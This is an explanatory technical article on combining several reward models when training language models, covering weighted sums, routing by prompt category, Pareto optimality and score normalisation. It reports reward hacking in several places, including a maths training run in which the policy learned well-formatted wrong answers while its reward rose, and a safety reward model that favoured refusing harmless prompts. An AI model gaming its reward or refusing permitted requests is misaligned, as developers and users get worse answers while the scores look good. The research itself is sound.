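# Combining several reward models in policy optimisation: weighted sums and category-specific reward models

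## Reward models, policy training and two ways to use several rewards

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually go through a late phase of training in which a program called a reward model scores their answers. This phase adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. Developers usually want answers that are helpful, safe, correct and reasonably short, and they often have a separate score for each quality. One way to use several scores is a weighted sum, or linear aggregation, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results, with the same weights for every question. The other, called categorised use or routing, sorts the questions into categories and scores the answers in each category with the reward model chosen for it.

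The prompt (x in the formulas below) is the text a user sends, and the response (y) is the text the model returns. A language model writes the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of the whole response, π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt is called a policy. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of training: pre-training on a large body of text, then supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, then reinforcement learning against a reward.

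### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model is trained to give a response a numerical score meant to represent its quality. Its training data usually consist of comparisons, because people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the InstructGPT project, in which about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward model was a fine-tuned language model with its last layer removed, so that it produced a single number instead of the next token.

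The Bradley-Terry formula connects those numbers to the comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where r is the reward model's score. Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), averaged over all pairs, where y_w is the response people preferred and y_l the one they did not. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by two points costs 0.13. A pair that it ranks wrongly by two points costs 2.13, so most of the correction goes to the mistakes.

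The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Rafailov and colleagues point out that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every score therefore leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. So a score of 3 on a cookery question and a score of 1 on an algebra problem do not show that the cookery answer is better. Reward models also predict human judgements imperfectly. In the InstructGPT project, contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose labels were not in the training data with about 70% accuracy.

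Some reward signals don't use comparisons. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a rule that extracts the final answer to a maths problem and checks it for an exact match, and another that gives a program a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. According to the survey of earlier work in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), such rules dominate in mathematics and logic, while learned reward models are used for open-ended prompts. Not all learned reward models follow the Bradley-Terry model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs judged by another language model, but trained its safety model on single responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe.

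### What the update does with a score

In the reinforcement learning phase, the policy generates responses, the reward signals score them, and an update makes responses that score above a baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely. The advantage, which is a response's score minus the baseline, sets both the direction and the size of the update, so a response with an advantage near zero has almost no effect.

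*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. Reusing one batch of samples for several updates tends to produce destructively large changes to the policy. PPO therefore clips the ratio of each choice's new probability to its old one, giving no further credit for pushing the ratio outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. On simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. For language models, PPO usually uses a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict the reward, and takes that prediction as its baseline.

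GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does away with that second network. As *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced it, explains, the policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt and the group supplies the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose two of eight responses to a maths problem are correct and score 1, and the other six are wrong and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight score the same, the policy learns nothing from the group.

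Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the loop of writing and scoring responses. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the policy's probabilities, divided by those of a reference model, can replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training then works directly on preference pairs and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Reward models can still be used to choose which of two candidate responses counts as preferred, as *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) mentions, so the choice between adding scores and routing them also arises for DPO.

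Most of these methods add a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

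and the best possible solution has a simple form: π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). The number β decides how hard the reward can pull. Suppose one response scores a point higher than another. With β at 0.5, training to the optimum multiplies its odds against the other by about 7. With β at 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. (It follows that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, which is worth remembering once several rewards go into one sum.) Practice varies a good deal. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* one of 0.001, and *AgentMath* (2025) leaves the penalty out to encourage exploration.

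The penalty is used because a reward model is reliable only on responses that resemble its training data. If training pushes the policy far enough, it may find bad responses that score well. This is called reward hacking, and it means the training score rises while the quality it was meant to measure gets worse. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal definition, in which a training reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some policy scores higher than another on the training reward but lower on the true one. Almost any learned reward is hackable in principle by this definition, so the practical question is whether training actually leads to hacking. DeepSeek-AI found that it could with learned rewards.

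### Three prompts and one formula

What makes a response good depends on the prompt. Suppose one person asks for a lentil soup recipe, another asks how much food Mike needs each week for three dogs that each eat half a pound a day, and a third asks how to make a bomb. (The last two examples come from *The Perfect Blend* by Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024.) There are many good soup recipes, and a reward model trained on people's preferences is a sensible way to tell the better from the worse. The dogs need 10.5 pounds, so an answer of 12 is wrong even if it is friendly and well organised. Clear steps and exact quantities improve a recipe, but they make a response to the bomb request worse.

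A single reward model has trouble covering helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. When users asked for something potentially harmful, the InstructGPT researchers prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, but in the final evaluations they asked contractors to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness, because these were what the researchers really cared about. Separate reward signals give developers a score for harm that they can weight more heavily later, which a single reward model trained on the helpfulness labels does not provide.

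Once there are several, both ways of using them fit one formula:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k(x)\, r_k(x,y)$$

Here r_k is the score from the k-th reward signal and w_k(x) is its weight on prompt x. The weights may depend on the prompt but not on the response. If they are constant, the formula is the weighted sum. If on each prompt one signal has weight 1 and the others have weight 0, the formula describes categorised use, and the rule or trained model that selects the signal is the router.

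Weights that change smoothly with the prompt lie between these two approaches. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model that rates a response on 19 objectives, including correctness and verbosity. A small network computes the weights from the prompt, and these are never negative and add up to one. They considered fixed weights "too rigid" because safety should count heavily on prompts that easily trigger unsafe responses but matters much less for help with maths. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) similarly argues that safe prompts may gain from more weight on helpfulness, since harmlessness is already largely satisfied on them. The reward model for Turkish law in *Mecellem Models* (2026) uses the same formula with five measures of legal quality and weights that depend on the area of law or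 the type of question.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a refusal of the bomb prompt scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, while working instructions score 1 and 0. Xu and colleagues give 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness as an example of weights that may suit safe prompts but fail on dangerous ones. With those weights, the instructions get a total reward of 0.9 and the refusal only 0.19.

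| Weights (helpfulness / safety) | Refusal | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| Constant, 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Smooth, 0.2 / 0.8 on this prompt | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Routed to the safety model, 0 / 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the row with equal weights, a sum with fixed weights ranks the bomb responses correctly, though only just. It would probably rank the soup responses correctly too. If every soup recipe scores 1 for safety, the safety term adds the same amount to each, so helpfulness decides the order. A weighted sum therefore still depends on the prompt when its weights are fixed, because the scores depend on the prompt. Problems start when a signal that should be the same for every response to some kind of prompt varies between them, or when no single set of weights gives the right order for all prompts.

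Real systems often combine weighted sums with category-specific rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* adds an accuracy reward and a format reward at equal weight for maths, coding and logic prompts. Each general query comes from either a safety dataset or a helpfulness dataset, and the matching reward model scores the response. In both cases, a further reward for keeping to one language is added. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, train one model on maths, code, instruction following and writing, and add up a separate list of rewards for each task. For example, maths uses correctness and length, while writing uses a rubric, length and a reward model's score. In the formula, the category determines which weights are zero, and several of the others can be positive together. A developer can therefore choose, separately for each signal, which prompts it should count on.

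The formula does not cover rules that combine rewards without summing them, such as giving credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. Xu and colleagues propose Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), which combines routing with pass-or-fail checks of this sort.

### Several qualities, or several estimates of one quality

Five reward models may measure different qualities, such as helpfulness, safety and brevity, or they may all be trained to measure the same quality. In the second case they form an ensemble, and they differ in their training data or random starting points. The arithmetic can be identical, since an average of five rewards is a weighted sum with every weight at one fifth, which is no doubt one reason people confuse the two setups.

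When two estimates of helpfulness disagree about a response, at least one is wrong, and averaging them is a reasonable way to reduce the error. But when a helpfulness model and a safety model disagree about bomb instructions, they may both be right. Averaging their scores then sets a trade-off between two goals, and the developer can't work out the right weights by collecting more data on either one. Averaging an ensemble also doesn't remove errors that all its members share, such as overrating long answers. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because the models shared systematic errors.

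The published terminology can be confusing. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* counts routing among the "ensemble strategies", although its router picks a single reward model for each input and averages nothing. The usage is defensible, since a router can also choose among models that all estimate overall quality and differ only in the topics they are good at. *RLAR* (2026) compares averaging and routing for such a pool, using the results of 50 leading reward models on a benchmark in which each prompt has one preferred response and three rejected ones. Averaging the scores of the top few models improved performance little, and averaging all 50 lowered it markedly, while letting a language model select one reward model per query looked more promising. Some of that decline is unsurprising, because a wider average includes weaker models, and raw scores from separately trained models may not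 share a scale. All 50 models were used to identify the one preferred response, so the result applies to ensembles and gives no reason to think that adding a safety score to a helpfulness score must fail in the same way.

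## The weighted sum: what it optimises and when one set of weights is enough

Adding rewards with fixed weights turns a problem with several goals into a problem with one. As *AETDICE* (2026) explains, the average of the weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages, so ordinary reinforcement learning on one combined score is enough. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), this convenience has made linear sums "by far the most popular" choice for decision problems with several objectives. Language model developers adopted the method early. Xu and colleagues cite half a dozen examples from 2020 to 2024, including Glaese and colleagues' 2022 dialogue agent. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) notes that a sum let developers reuse the standard training pipeline.

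### The objective and its solution

With a KL penalty, the policy maximises the average weighted sum minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. The best possible policy has the same form as for a single reward, with the sum in its place:

$$\pi_w(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)\Big)$$

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. *EXACT* (2026) derives the formula for a single reward R. For a fixed prompt, it sets the derivative of the objective with respect to each response's probability to zero, using a multiplier λ to hold the total probability at one. This gives R − β(log(π/π_ref) + 1) + λ = 0. Solving for π gives π_ref · exp(R/β) times a constant, and the requirement that the probabilities add up to one fixes the constant. The solution is unique because the KL penalty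 makes the objective strictly concave, so it has a single highest point. PPO and GRPO only approximate this objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, so the formula gives the policy that training moves towards, and a real run may stop well short of it.

The effect of a weight is easiest to see by comparing two responses to the same prompt:

$$\log\frac{\pi_w(y_1|x)}{\pi_w(y_2|x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)} + \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\beta}\big(r_k(x,y_1) - r_k(x,y_2)\big)$$

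Each reward adds its own term to the log-odds of one response over another. With β at 0.1, raising the weight on helpfulness by 0.1 makes the odds of a response that scores one point higher on helpfulness about 2.7 times as large.

Differentiating the solution shows what happens to the average scores on a prompt when one weight changes and the others stay put:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r_j]}{\partial w_k} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_j, r_k)$$

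The covariance is positive if responses that score high on one reward tend to score high on the other, and negative if they tend to score low on the other. A reward's covariance with itself is its variance, which is never negative, so putting more weight on helpfulness never lowers average helpfulness, but it may raise or lower average harmlessness. When the policy already gives nearly the same response every time, the covariances are close to zero and changing the weights has almost no effect. A weight is therefore a poor guide to the outcome. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) makes this point with the example of a power plant, where doubling the reward for output need not double the output. It calls the usual practice of setting weights, training, looking at the behaviour and adjusting the weights "semi-blind".

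Zhou and colleagues used the closed-form solution to extend DPO to several objectives. The policy learns from comparisons on one objective, while the remaining rewards enter the loss as a margin. They trained a series of models with different weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, using 10,000 examples from a dataset that labels the two separately. The resulting trade-offs were at least as good as those from reinforcement learning on the weighted sum, and training used about a third of the compute. They still had to train a separate model for each set of weights.

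### Two prompts that one weight can serve

Suppose helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has weight 1 − w, with invented scores given as (helpfulness, harmlessness). On a harmful prompt, complying scores (0.9, 0.1) and refusing scores (0.1, 1.0). Refusing loses 0.8 in helpfulness and gains 0.9 in harmlessness, so it has the higher weighted sum when 0.9(1 − w) > 0.8w, or w < 0.529. On an ordinary prompt, answering scores (0.9, 0.95) and refusing scores (0.1, 1.0). Refusing now gains only 0.05 in harmlessness for the same loss of helpfulness, so answering has the higher weighted sum when w > 0.059.

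Any weight between 0.059 and 0.529 gets both prompts right, so the developer doesn't have to sort them.

Xu and colleagues argue that a linear combination of two such conflicting rewards "inevitably results in reduced gains for both metrics", even when the two kinds of prompt don't overlap. That is too strong for this example. With w = 0.3 and no KL penalty, the best policy refuses the harmful prompt and answers the ordinary one, exactly as it would if harmlessness alone scored the first prompt and helpfulness alone scored the second. The weighted sum does shrink the margin by which the right response outscores the wrong one, and this margin matters when there is a KL penalty. The table assumes β = 0.1 and a reference model that is equally likely to answer or refuse.

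| Prompt and right response | Margin, separate rewards | Margin, sum with w = 0.3 | Probability, separate rewards | Probability, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: refuse | 0.90 | 0.39 | 99.99% | 98.0% |
| Ordinary: answer | 0.80 | 0.205 | 99.97% | 88.6% |

So at the same β, the sum does worse on both prompts, and much worse on the ordinary one. A developer could make up the loss on the ordinary prompt by lowering β to about 0.026, but every error in the reward models would then have a larger effect. If the harmlessness model wrongly scored one ordinary answer 0.1 below another, the odds between them would shift by a factor of about 15. With separate rewards, that model would not affect ordinary prompts. The loss also depends on the training algorithm. GRPO divides by the spread of scores within each group, so if a group contains only answers with one score and refusals with another,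 the advantages are the same whether the margin is 0.8 or 0.205. The reduction that Xu and colleagues describe therefore occurs under some settings but not all.

### What the sum can reach on the Pareto front

The same two prompts show what a weighted sum can and cannot select. In the definition that Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, use, one policy dominates another if its average score is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto optimal, and the average scores of all such policies make up the Pareto front. If the two prompts are equally common, the four fixed ways of handling them give these averages:

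| Behaviour | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weights w that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0.10 | 1.00 | below 0.059 |
| Refuse the harmful, answer the ordinary | 0.50 | 0.975 | 0.059 to 0.529 |
| Answer both | 0.90 | 0.525 | above 0.529 |
| Answer the harmful, refuse the ordinary | 0.50 | 0.55 | none |

The second behaviour dominates the fourth, so the fourth never maximises the weighted sum when both weights are positive. A policy can also choose between behaviours at random. If it follows the second behaviour half the time and the third the other half, it averages 0.70 and 0.75, halfway between those two rows. Mixtures like this can reach any point on the straight lines between the fixed behaviours' scores.

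Qiu and colleagues prove that when policies may be random, the reachable averages always form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. They also prove that the policies a weighted sum can select, taken over all positive weights, are exactly the Pareto optimal ones. If the two averages are plotted as a point on a graph, all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and maximising the total means sliding that line outwards until it last touches the reachable set. Changing the weights tilts the line, and if the set has no dents, some tilt will touch each Pareto optimal point. If policies must be deterministic, the reachable set is a scatter of separate points, and some Pareto optimal points may sit in a dent where no choice of weights selects them. The guarantee therefore covers a language model that samples its responses, which is a random policy, but not one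 that always picks the most probable token, which is deterministic.

Papers disagree about whether weighted sums can reach the whole front. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, report that for more than a decade researchers thought the reachable set was non-convex and concluded that weighted sums would miss part of the front. Their proof of convexity contradicts this for stochastic policies that depend only on the current state. But Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, still write that fixed weights "provably" fail on non-convex fronts. They consider the problem critical for language models because the mapping from a network's parameters to its average scores is non-convex. However, a non-convex mapping can still produce a convex set of outcomes. The objection would hold if a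 network were too limited to represent the necessary mixtures of responses, since the convexity proofs let a policy assign any probability to any response. Whether that happens in large language models is an empirical question. Adaptive weights outperformed fixed ones in Lu, Wang and colleagues' experiments, but they also found that some objectives are learned faster than others, which could explain the result even if the front is convex.

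A point that is reachable in theory may still be hard to reach in practice. Lu, Herman and Yu show that nearly all weights lead to a corner of the polytope. In the example, the mixtures between the second and third rows are optimal only at w = 0.529, where they all tie, so training could end up at any of them. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, warn that such ties can make the policy jump as the weights change.

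Lu, Herman and Yu remedy this by adding a strongly concave term to the reward, and a KL penalty has a similar effect. With β at 0.1 and the same even-handed reference model, the probability of refusing the harmful prompt falls gradually, from 79% at w = 0.45 to 62% at 0.5 and 23% at 0.6. However, the policy is no longer exactly on the Pareto front. For refusals, developers usually want the corners anyway, because nobody would deploy a policy that refuses only half of all bomb requests, even though it may be Pareto optimal.

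### A third prompt that no single weight can serve

A third prompt might be harmless but look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. If the harmlessness model wrongly treats it as harmful, an answer might score (0.9, 0.05) and a refusal (0.1, 1.0). The answer then gets the higher weighted sum only if 0.8w is greater than 0.95(1 − w), which requires w above 0.543. Refusing the harmful prompt requires w below 0.529, so no single weight gives the right result on all three prompts.

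The problem is in the scores rather than the linearity of the sum. If the three prompts are equally common, the right behaviour averages 0.633 for helpfulness and 0.667 for harmlessness. A policy that complies with the harmful prompt and refuses the innocent one averages 0.633 and 0.683. By these scores the wrong behaviour dominates the right one, which is therefore not on the Pareto front. A more complex formula would not help either, as long as it applies the same rule to every prompt and rewards higher scores on both qualities. It would have to rank the answer to the innocent prompt, at (0.9, 0.05), above the refusal, and the refusal above the answer to the harmful prompt, at (0.9, 0.1). That is impossible, because the harmful answer is scored as equally helpful and more harmless than the innocent one.

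More generally, because a policy can choose its response to each prompt separately, the weight ranges for all the prompts overlap (if only at a single point) exactly when the desired behaviour is Pareto optimal according to the reward models. If the ranges don't overlap, the developer has to correct the scores or let the weights depend on the prompt.

Real reward models make this mistake. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on about 70,000 pairs of responses from two safety datasets and tested it on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions worded like dangerous ones. The model scored the right response higher 99.3% of the time when that response was a refusal, but only 13.6% of the time when it was an answer, which is far worse than guessing.

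They also built a model that scores responses on ten separate safety rules, and compared ways of weighting the rules. Accuracy on the harmless questions was 72.4% with one fixed set of weights and 73.6% with a small network that chose weights for each prompt. Large general-purpose language models acting as judges got between 90% and 96%, which suggests that better scores can improve accuracy on these prompts more than flexible weights can. GPT-4o got 95.6% on these prompts but only 39% on a set of questions that a model should decline. Over all five groups of safety prompts, the fixed weights did better than the network, at 88.5% against 86.0%. These figures measure how well reward models rank pairs of responses, and none of the rewards was used to train a policy.

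### Good averages and bad responses

One way to judge a policy with several goals is to average each score over many responses and then judge the averages. The other is to judge each response on all its scores and then average the verdicts. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first with a company that processes many videos a day and cares about average power use and speed, and the second with a patient who will go through a treatment only once. The two methods always agree for a weighted sum, so a weighted sum cannot express a preference for one over the other. Each run of a chatbot normally serves a different user, and *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) recommends judging outcomes one at a time in that situation.

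Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the policy has three possible responses. A full explanation with no warning scores (1, 0), a bare warning scores (0, 1), and a short explanation with a warning scores (0.45, 0.45). Whatever the weight, one of the first two responses gets a total of at least 0.5, so the third, which always gets 0.45, never wins. This is correct on average, because a policy that alternates between the first two responses scores 0.5 on both counts. But every person who asks gets a response that is missing something important, either the explanation or the warning.

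A developer who wanted at least 0.4 on both scores every time would choose the third response. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) gives a required minimum on each objective as an example of a nonlinear preference, and no fixed weights can reproduce such a preference here. A KL penalty helps a little. With equal weights and a reference model that gives each response a third of the time, the optimised model gives the third response 23% of the time at β = 0.1, but only 4% at β = 0.02.

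This problem occurs only when the compromise scores worse than a mixture of the extremes. If the short explanation scored (0.6, 0.6), any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. A developer can also reward a response only if it meets both minimums. In language model training the whole response usually gets a single score, so this rule is no harder to use with PPO or GRPO than a sum.

### Correlation, scale and difficulty

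How carefully the weights must be chosen depends largely on whether the rewards rise together. If the same response comes first on every reward, any positive weights will choose it. The ten safety rules of Li, Chen and colleagues seem to come close to this. Random weights gave an accuracy of 84.2% and equal weights 85.5%, while their own method, which gives less weight to rules whose ratings are spread almost evenly over the scale, reached 88.5%. With a different starting model, equal weights gave 77.7%, random weights 80.6% and their method 83.1%. In both cases, the best and worst of these weightings differed by less than six points.

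The rewards should also be on comparable scales, because multiplying a reward by ten has the same effect on the sum as multiplying its weight by ten.

Even when the scales match and the weights rank the best response first, the policy may not learn to produce that response if one reward is much harder to earn than the others. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on maths problems with equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. In one run, the policy learned to write short, well-formatted but wrong answers. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the score for correct answers fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

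A correct answer with the right format and length scores 3, and a wrong answer with the right format and length scores 2, so the sum is highest for the response we want. The problem is how GRPO optimises it. Suppose that in a group of eight responses, one is correct but badly formatted and too long, for a total of 1, and the other seven are wrong but have the right format and length, for a total of 2 each. The correct response gets an advantage of −2.65 and each wrong one gets +0.38, so the update makes the only correct response less likely.

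Over the whole of training, equal weights cut the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three maths benchmarks from 55.9% to 37.5%, while its format compliance rose from 25.6% to 94.4%. The same sum nearly doubled the accuracy of a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, from 8.5% to 15.9%. Unequal difficulty can therefore cause failure but doesn't always. Fixed weights also don't have to be equal. In the group of eight, a weight of 3 on correctness would raise the correct response's total to 3, above the others' 2, and the update would then favour it.

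## Bringing reward scores to a common scale

The scores in the soup, bomb and medicine examples all run from 0 to 1, so they are easy to add. But real reward signals rarely share a range. A format check may give 0 or 1 while a score for correct tool use runs from −3 to 3, and a reward model trained on comparisons has no fixed range.

### Why equal weights can have unequal effects

Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so the overall level of those scores is arbitrary. This is mostly harmless in a plain sum. If a safety model scores every answer to a prompt 10 points too high, all the totals rise by 10, and GRPO removes the excess when it subtracts the group's mean. The level matters when a developer compares scores across prompts, sets a threshold or puts the scores through a nonlinear formula.

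The spread of the scores matters straight away. In principle, Bradley-Terry scores share a unit, since a lead of one point always means a 73% chance of being preferred. But that unit measures how predictable people's choices are, not how much the choices matter. If contractors nearly always agree about which answer is more polite but often disagree about which is more accurate, the politeness model will tend to have the wider spread.

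Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that, when GRPO is used with uncorrelated rewards and a very large group, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. They simulated two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. With equal weights, the total has a standard deviation of about 5.1, so the advantage has a correlation of 0.20 with the first reward and 0.98 with the second.

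Suppose a developer gives a weight of 1 to both a safety reward with a standard deviation of 1 and a helpfulness reward with a standard deviation of 5. A response that is two standard deviations safer than another but one standard deviation less helpful gains 2 points and loses 5, so it scores lower overall. It would score higher if both rewards were measured in standard deviations. The equal weights therefore have the same effect as weighting the standardised scores 1 for safety and 5 for helpfulness.

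Effective weights can also drift from the nominal ones when the scales match, because GRPO rescales every group. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) gives the algebra for an auxiliary reward b with a small weight λ. If every response in a group gets the same main reward, only the auxiliary reward still varies, and the advantage becomes

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda\,(b_i - \bar b)}{\lambda\, s_b} = \frac{b_i - \bar b}{s_b}$$

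where s_b is the standard deviation of b in the group. The weight cancels. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) uses λ = 0.1, too small for the auxiliary reward ever to reverse the order set by the main one, and yet in such a group the auxiliary reward drives the update at full strength.

### Comparing each response with a baseline

One remedy is to measure how much better a response is than some other response to the same prompt. Xu and colleagues replace the raw score in CGPO with

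$$R_{\text{calib}}(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{base}})\big)$$

For prompts from an earlier training set, the baseline y_base is the example answer or preferred response in that set. For other prompts, the reference model generates a baseline before reinforcement learning starts. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the predicted probability that the response beats the baseline.

If a soup recipe scores 3 and its baseline scores 2, while an algebra answer scores 1 and its baseline scores −1, the recipe has the higher raw score. The algebra answer has the higher calibrated score, 0.88 against 0.73, because it improves more on its baseline. This comparison is fair only if the baselines are about equally good, and a single sampled baseline may be unusually good or bad. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) averages the calibrated score over several reference responses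 to make it more stable.

Subtracting the baseline removes the arbitrary level of each model's scores, and the sigmoid stops one extreme score from dominating an update. Together they reduce differences in spread between models but do not remove them. If two models' scores have standard deviations of 1 and 5, moving from one standard deviation below the baseline to one above it raises the calibrated score by 0.46 for the first model and 0.99 for the second, so the ratio between them falls from five to about two.

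The sigmoid is also nearly flat at both ends. Raising a response's score from 6 points below its baseline to 4 points below adds less than 0.02 to the transformed reward, so the policy gets little reward for improving a very bad answer.

### The log-sigmoid transform

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, take the logarithm of that probability:

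$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The same increase from −6 to −4 now adds almost 2 points, while an increase from 4 to 6 points above the reference adds less than 0.02. Training therefore concentrates on responses that are still poor.

The logarithm follows from how Wang and colleagues define the goal. They call a response good if people would prefer it to the reference response, and they want a policy whose probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y|x) · P(good|x,y)^(1/β), which is the reference model with more weight on responses likely to be good. The best policy under a KL penalty has this form when the reward u is the logarithm of P(good|x,y). The Bradley-Terry formula gives P(good|x,y) as the sigmoid of the response's reward score minus the reference response's score.

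With several qualities, the goal becomes a response that is good on all of them. If the judgements are independent once the prompt and response are fixed, the probability of passing all of them is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the developer can simply add the transformed rewards. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two responses:

| Response | Chance of being good on A | Chance of being good on B | Sum of raw leads | Sum of log-sigmoids | Chance of being good on both |
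|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | −0.21 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | −0.81 | 0.45 |

The raw sum gives the responses equal scores. With the transformed sum, training makes the odds of the balanced response about 1.8 times as large when β is 1, and about 400 times as large when β is 0.1. The transformed sum is close to a logical AND, and it would help with the question about two medicines, where the short explanation with a warning never had the highest raw sum.

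The sum is only a soft AND, however, so a high chance of being good on one quality can offset a lower chance on the other. A response with chances of 1 and 0.5 scores 0.5, slightly above the 0.49 for a response with a 0.7 chance on each. The independence assumption can also fail. If two reward models measure nearly the same thing and both give a response a 0.7 chance, its real chance of passing both is about 0.7, but the sum corresponds to 0.49.

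Wang and colleagues tested the method on public helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy and PPO as the training algorithm. They compared the transformed sum with a weighted sum of raw scores, trying nine weights and keeping the best. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum produced more wins at every distance from the starting model, and the gap grew large where the policy trained on the raw sum had begun to hack its rewards. This test suits a method designed to produce responses that do well on both qualities, so a developer who would accept a bigger loss on one quality for a gain on the other might see less benefit.

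They also tried the two steps separately on helpfulness alone. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected in theory, because subtracting an amount that depends only on the prompt does not change the optimal policy. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference gave worse results than using the raw scores.

The choice of reference therefore matters a lot. For harmlessness on its own, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, estimated from 64 sampled responses. When they combined the two rewards in PPO, they lowered the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile, because the raw sum had worked best with slightly more weight on it. A low reference is easy to beat, so training soon shifts to the other quality. The references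 therefore affect the balance between the rewards, as weights do, and someone still has to choose them.

### Standardising each reward within a group

GRPO already standardises the total, so another remedy is to standardise each reward before adding:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{ik} - \text{mean}(r_{1k},\dots,r_{Gk})}{\text{std}(r_{1k},\dots,r_{Gk})}$$

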